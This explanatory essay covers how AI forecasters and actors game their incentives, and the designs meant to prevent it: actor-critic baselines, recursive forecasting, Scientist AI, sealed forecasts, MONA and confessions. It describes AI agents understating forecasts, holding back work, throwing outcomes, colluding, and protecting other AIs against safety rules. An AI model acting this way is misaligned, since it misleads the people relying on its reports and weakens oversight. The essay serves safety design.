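Many developers already train an actor and a forecaster together. In actor–critic learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic forecasts how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely if its reward exceeds the forecast and less likely if it falls short. The actor is therefore scored on the outcome minus the forecast (y − f), the same score that led the ticket agent to report 70 when it expected 100. But the actor can't report a low forecast to raise its score, because the critic makes the forecast before the actor chooses and is trained only for accuracy.

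Subtracting the critic's forecast doesn't change which behaviour training favours. Suppose the ticket agent works all week with probability p and closes 100 tickets, and otherwise stops early and closes 80. If the critic forecasts b, the agent's average score is

p(100 − b) + (1 − p)(80 − b) = 80 + 20p − b.

Raising p improves the score at a rate of 20, whatever b is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general result. Let π(a) be the probability that the actor takes action a, and let ∇ be the slope with respect to the actor's parameters. The forecast's contribution to the average adjustment is

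b Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and the forecast's effects cancel.

Developers subtract the forecast, b, because it makes training less noisy. If p is one half and b is 0, the slope estimated from a single week is 200 when the agent works all week and −160 when it stops early. Both are far from the true slope of 20, which is their average. If b is 90, the estimate is 20 in both cases.

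The cancellation requires b to be the same whichever action the actor takes. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains how a forecast that depends on the action can bias training. Suppose a full week of work produces a result of 100 and a short week produces 80, but the critic uses the time worked to forecast 95 and 70. The full week beats its forecast by 5 and the short week by 10, so training favours stopping early. Perfect forecasts would be no better, because the difference would be zero either way and the agent would learn nothing.

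The actor's score must also not influence the forecast, b. If the developer let that score train the critic, lowering b by one ticket would raise the score by one, and training would keep lowering b without the agent closing any more tickets. Developers prevent this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the forecast as a fixed number when adjusting the actor.

The critic's forecasts rise as the actor improves, much as companies raise targets after good results. This doesn't produce a ratchet effect, because training compares each action with a forecast made just before it and doesn't penalise the action for raising later forecasts.

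### Grading early forecasts with later ones

A critic can learn quickly when rewards arrive soon, but a three-month forecast takes three months to check. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, considers a model that pursues only near-term rewards. If developers have always graded its long-range forecasts immediately, by how convincing they look, the model will write convincing forecasts even if it could write accurate ones.

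The proposed remedy is a chain of forecasts. To forecast an election on 7 November, the developer asks the model in October who will win. In September, the developer asks the model to predict its October answer, and in August, its September answer. The developer grades the August and September answers against the following month's answer, and the October answer against the election result.

Suppose that in September a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election, and that October's polls are equally likely to raise that chance to 80% or lower it to 20%. If the October forecast will be honest, the September prediction of it with the smallest average squared error is 50%, which is also the candidate's true chance in September. The best prediction of an honest October forecast is therefore an honest forecast of the election.

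If the developer never checked the result, the model could also avoid any penalty by forecasting 50% every month, because its forecasts would all agree. Checking the result rewards the model for reporting its actual estimate in October. If that estimate is 80%, its expected Brier loss is 0.16 for reporting it and 0.25 for repeating 50%. The September forecast then has to match October's, and the August forecast has to match September's.

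The developer must also train each forecast only on its own score. The table shows what happens if the developer instead trains the model on the total score for September and October. The model forecast 50% in September, and its actual estimate is now 80%.

| October forecast | Squared gap from September's forecast | Expected loss against the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
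| 65% | 0.023 | 0.183 | 0.205 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The model would get its best total score by moving its forecast only halfway to what it believes. A model that cared about the scores of its earlier forecasts could do the same even if the developer made no such mistake. Arun mentions collusion between forecasts as a possible problem but is unsure how serious it would be.

The chain of forecasts also depends on an accurate final measurement. If the model predicts that someone will tamper with the measurement, it will forecast the false reading. A bias shared by the forecasts can also grow along the chain, because a model that predicts its later forecasts will be optimistic will raise its earlier ones. Training should penalise the resulting errors.

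Recursive forecasting doesn't remove the need to separate forecasting from acting. Arun notes that self-fulfilling forecasts become much harder to handle if the AI acts in the world between forecasts. A ticket agent that forecast a quarter's total in August could spend September making its forecast come true. Using the model only for forecasts would prevent this, but Arun says it might severely limit the model's usefulness. The proposal is an argument about incentives, and Arun offers no experiments to support it.

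### A predictor with no stake in the result

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a forecaster that never learns to prefer one outcome to another. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such a preference with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true.

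*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides the design into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce a misleading or self-serving argument, as long as the estimator can judge it and nothing happens without the estimator's approval.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the formal argument for this design. The argument concerns the part that outputs probabilities, called the predictor, and has four premises about accuracy and three about safety.

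#### Premises about accuracy

The first premise is that developers can label each training record as either an observed fact, such as a measurement or a program's output, or something that somebody said. If the ticket agent writes that the queue is difficult, developers record only that the agent wrote this. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

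The second is that the predictor will learn to explain people's statements instead of imitating them. Training also requires the predictor to estimate whether each claim someone makes is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become its main explanations because one fact can explain what many people say, though they treat this as an assumption that needs testing.

The third premise is that training brings the predictor close to the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a broad set of starting assumptions. The training objective must reach its minimum only at that posterior. The fourth premise is that the predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is not. Bengio and colleagues prove this, but their proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

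#### Consequence invariance

An accurate predictor could still learn to influence outcomes if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. Consequence invariance requires that no training signal depend on those effects. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as choosing between versions of the predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out.

In the example of the posted ticket forecast, a false 100% scored better than the honest 67%, so a developer who kept whichever version scored best in use would keep the one that exaggerated. Under consequence invariance, the developer compares versions only on the fixed dataset. The developer can add results observed after release to the data for a later training run, but can't use them to reward the current predictor.

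The predictor can still forecast its own effects if someone asks. During training, developers ask it "if you answered q, how likely would the event be?" for different values of q. For the posted ticket forecast, the correct answers are 40% if q is 0%, 60% if q is 50%, and 80% if q is 100%. Separate code, called the scaffold, can then look for a forecast that will still be right after the manager posts it. In this example, that forecast is 67%.

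In the bank-run example, three different forecasts would each have been correct once published. The scaffold would choose among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. People would then decide openly which future to favour, whereas in ordinary retraining the starting forecast determines the outcome. But Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to "if you answered q" questions is still an open problem.

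Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on swapping possible futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the starting assumptions. It requires training to treat a predictor exactly the same as a version of that predictor with those futures swapped.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry, but they leave the exact relation between the mathematical condition and the practical rule for future work.

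#### Premises about safety

The safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as gradually weakening human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. The predictor would have to understate the risk repeatedly to carry out a harmful plan.

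That need for coordination is the first safety premise. The second is that few predictors at any given level of accuracy make errors in such a pattern. The third is that training doesn't greatly increase their share, because it has no signal that leads towards them. The theorem combines these:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

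The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either in practice, and experiments could show that R is too large but could not by themselves show that it is small. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that can harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single false belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000.

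The theorem also doesn't establish that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe to use, because many small, individually acceptable risks could add up. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The theorem gives little protection against the misreporting in the ticket example, because forecasting 80 tickets instead of 100 takes one error, not thousands. Consequence invariance helps more because it removes the reward for that error.

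#### Objections to Scientist AI

Critics object that the line between a predictor and an agent is too sharp. A program that rates chess moves is a predictor, but it becomes a chess player once someone always plays the highest-rated move. Defenders reply that training still matters, because an agent trained on results learns to adjust its outputs to whatever people do in response, including attempts to stop it. An honest predictor gives the same answer however people plan to use it, except when their reaction would change the event. This reply seems right for a predictor that people consult occasionally, but weaker when software acts on every answer.

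Another objection is that the predictor might develop a goal by accident and hide it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to explain its forecasts in ordinary language and assign a consistent probability to each step, which makes a false explanation hard to maintain. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the network could contain beliefs that never appear in its explanations.

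Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, since observations alone often fit several causal explanations. Such a system can still learn from other people's experiments if its training data includes the results, and knowing that causes come before their effects also helps. Even so, a system that designs its own experiments might learn faster, so companies might prefer it.

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio said the first versions would probably not satisfy all the mathematical conditions. The experiments to test the assumptions will therefore use systems that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

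### Other ways to cut the link

Scientist AI limits what the forecaster learns from. A developer can also prevent the forecast from affecting the outcome used to score it. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring an AI only on forecasts that nobody reads. For example, a random device could seal the posted ticket forecast in one week out of 20. The developer would score the forecaster in those weeks and give it a fixed reward in the others. The forecaster can't influence the engineers in a sealed week, so it does best by forecasting 60%, the team's true chance when nobody sees a forecast.

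The forecast is then slightly wrong whenever people read it, because posting 60% raises the team's chance to 64%. The forecaster also learns only from the sealed weeks, which are a twentieth of the total. It should have no way of knowing which weeks are sealed, because its behaviour in the others never affects its reward. Sealing doesn't help if the forecaster also does the work, because it could still hold back in a sealed week to make failure easier to predict.

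#### Approval before results

A developer can instead change how the actor earns its reward. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate before knowing the outcome, and training never credits an action with later rewards.

Suppose the ticket agent could hold back ten tickets this week to get an easier target next week. Under this method, it would lose ten points now and gain nothing from the easier target, unless the overseer approved of holding back. The agent still has an incentive to do things that only look good to the overseer. *MONA* accepts this risk because a trick completed in one step should be easier to detect than one spread over many.

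The method also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise. If the overseer approved Monday's forecast without waiting for Friday's result, the agent would have no reason to make the forecast come true. But it might learn to write forecasts that sound sensible, which is the problem that recursive forecasting is meant to solve.

#### Rewards for an honest report

OpenAI has trained models to write what it calls confessions. After finishing a task, the model reports whether it followed its instructions, and a grader rewards the report only for honesty. The report's score doesn't affect the reward for the task, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it took a shortcut.

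This is easier to arrange for a report than for a forecast, because the model can't change work it has already finished. Damani and colleagues used the same advantage when they applied their calibration reward only to the text after the answer. After Friday evening, the ticket agent could list the tickets it closed without being sure it had solved the problem. The list would not tell the manager on Monday how many tickets to expect, but it would make the count used to train the forecaster more accurate.

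#### Diagrams of incentives

A causal diagram can help a developer find links these methods missed. It has a box for each decision, event and reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing an event only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that event to its reward.

Suppose the manager separates the forecaster from the ticket agent but lets the agent describe the queue, and then uses the forecast as the agent's target. The description affects the forecast, the forecast sets the target, and the target affects the agent's reward, so the agent can still lower its target by making the queue sound difficult. Removing any one of these links removes the incentive to do so.

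The diagram is only as complete as the developer's knowledge. People can easily forget an arrow from a forecaster's published record to the company's decision to keep or replace the forecaster. The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is or whether a model has learned to act on it.

### Where separation is hardest

#### Two copies of one model

The easiest way to get a separate forecaster is to copy the actor, but the copy misses the same problems the actor misses. In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, one copy forecast another's success, and the forecasts were still far too high. If a model learned to forecast low numbers because its earlier training used y minus f as the score, its copy will probably forecast low numbers too.

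A copy might also favour the actor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs, and says models may have learned this by imitating people. A developer can reduce these problems by making the copy before the actor trains on any reward that depends on forecasts. The developer can then train the copy separately for accuracy, as Damani and colleagues did with their classifier. Bengio estimates that adding an equally capable monitor to an existing AI roughly doubles the computing power required.

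#### An actor that aims at the forecast

Separation can also fail if the actor sees the forecast. If the ticket agent treats the forecast as its target and stops when it gets there, a forecast of 80 would, as before, be much more accurate than one of 100. A separate forecaster trained by reinforcement learning on its accuracy would therefore learn to forecast 80. Although it handles no tickets itself, it would reduce the work done as much as an agent that did both jobs.

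Rewarding the agent for every ticket removes its reason to stop early. Hiding the forecast until Friday prevents the forecaster from influencing the agent, even if the agent has already learned to stop early. The manager can do both, but hiding the forecast prevents the agent from using it to plan the week.

#### An actor with better information

The actor often knows the most about the outcome. A separate forecaster that reads only the queue's records might miss by 12 tickets on average, while the ticket agent's own estimate misses by 8. Notes from the agent could make the forecaster as accurate as the agent, but the agent could then mislead it by choosing what to include, as the Treasury could with the OBR.

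The labelling in Scientist AI offers a partial solution. The forecaster would treat a note as something the agent said, and learn from past weeks how far to trust it. If the agent always predicts 30 fewer tickets than it closes, the forecaster can learn to add 30. But if the agent writes 70 every week, whatever it expects, the notes contain no information about what it expects. The manager therefore also has to make sure that the agent gains nothing from a lower or higher forecast.

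#### A planner that keeps asking

A predictor with no goals can become part of a system that has one. Suppose a program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to get 100 tickets closed, takes the action with the highest estimate, and repeats this all week. The predictor only produces estimates, but the whole system pursues the goal of closing 100 tickets. If sending customers a discouraging message would reduce the number of difficult requests, the program may find and send it.

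Searching for the plan with the highest forecast also tends to select plans whose chances the predictor overestimates. Suppose the program compares 10,000 plans, each with a true 50% chance of success, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best-looking plan will have a forecast of about 69%, although it is no better than the rest. The same errors would do little harm if someone asked about only one plan.

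Bengio accepts that people will use the predictor in this way and told 80,000 Hours that LawZero intends to build an agent from it. He warned that an agent trained separately could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network that answers different kinds of questions, and rejecting any action whose risk the network can't estimate reliably.

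This partly reverses the separation, since one network would again both propose and judge actions. It could still work if the network's training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers. But Bengio and colleagues' proof covers only the predictor, and they leave agents built from it for later work.

### A design for the ticket agent

The support manager can combine several of these measures. In this design, each of the company's 40 support teams has its own ticket agent, and one separate forecaster covers all the teams.

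The manager gives each agent one point per closed ticket and sets no target. Each week, engineers check a random ten of the roughly 100 tickets an agent has closed and deduct 20 points for each one it didn't solve. A false closure therefore earns one point but loses two on average. The engineers count all tickets from one complaint as one, so an agent can't gain by splitting a complaint into several tickets.

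The forecaster reads the queue's records directly and treats the agents' notes as claims that may be wrong. Each Monday, it predicts how many tickets each team will close with and without extra computing capacity. The agents and engineers don't see these forecasts. The manager does, except that each week a program seals the forecasts for two randomly chosen teams until Friday. For those two teams, the manager tosses a coin to assign any spare capacity. The developer uses only these teams' results, about 100 a year, to train the forecaster and choose between versions of it.

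| Measure | Incentive it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A flat rate per ticket, with no target | Understating forecasts, holding back work | The manager can't use targets to motivate |
| Random checks by engineers | Closing tickets without solving them | Engineers' time for ten checks per team |
| A separate forecaster | Failing on purpose to make a forecast accurate | A second model, and some lost information |
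| Scoring only sealed forecasts | Exaggerating to change the result | No forecast for two teams a week, and slower learning |
| Sharing capacity by the forecaster's comparison | Agents overstating to win capacity | Some capacity goes to the wrong team |
| Keeping forecasts from the agents | Aiming at the forecast, searching for its errors | Agents plan without the forecasts |
| A separately rewarded report on Friday | Hiding doubtful closures | Someone has to grade the reports |

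The coin tosses lose few tickets. Suppose extra capacity would close 30 more tickets in one queue and 15 in another. A coin toss sends the capacity to the wrong queue half the time, which loses 7.5 tickets on average. If one allocation in 20 uses a coin toss, the average loss is less than half a ticket per allocation. The tosses also test forecasts for allocations that the manager would otherwise never try.

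The sealed forecasts describe weeks in which nobody reacts to them. This makes them useful to a manager deciding whether a team needs help, who has to know what will happen without it. They are less useful for customers, who want to know what will happen after the manager has responded.

An agent can still gain by choosing easy tickets, because every ticket earns the same point. The manager could award more points for difficult tickets, but would then need someone other than the agent to judge the difficulty. *AI Safety* similarly recommends adding independent checks to a predictor's forecasts, because no single component is reliable enough to judge every proposed action.

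The biggest drawback of separating the two roles may be losing information that only the agents have. The manager can measure this loss by training one copy of the agent on the Soviet-style bonus formula and comparing its forecasts with the separate forecaster's over the same simulated weeks. If the copy's forecasts are off by 8 tickets and the forecaster's by 12, the manager has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies a bonus that gives the agent reasons to move work between weeks and to overstate its forecast when capacity is at stake.
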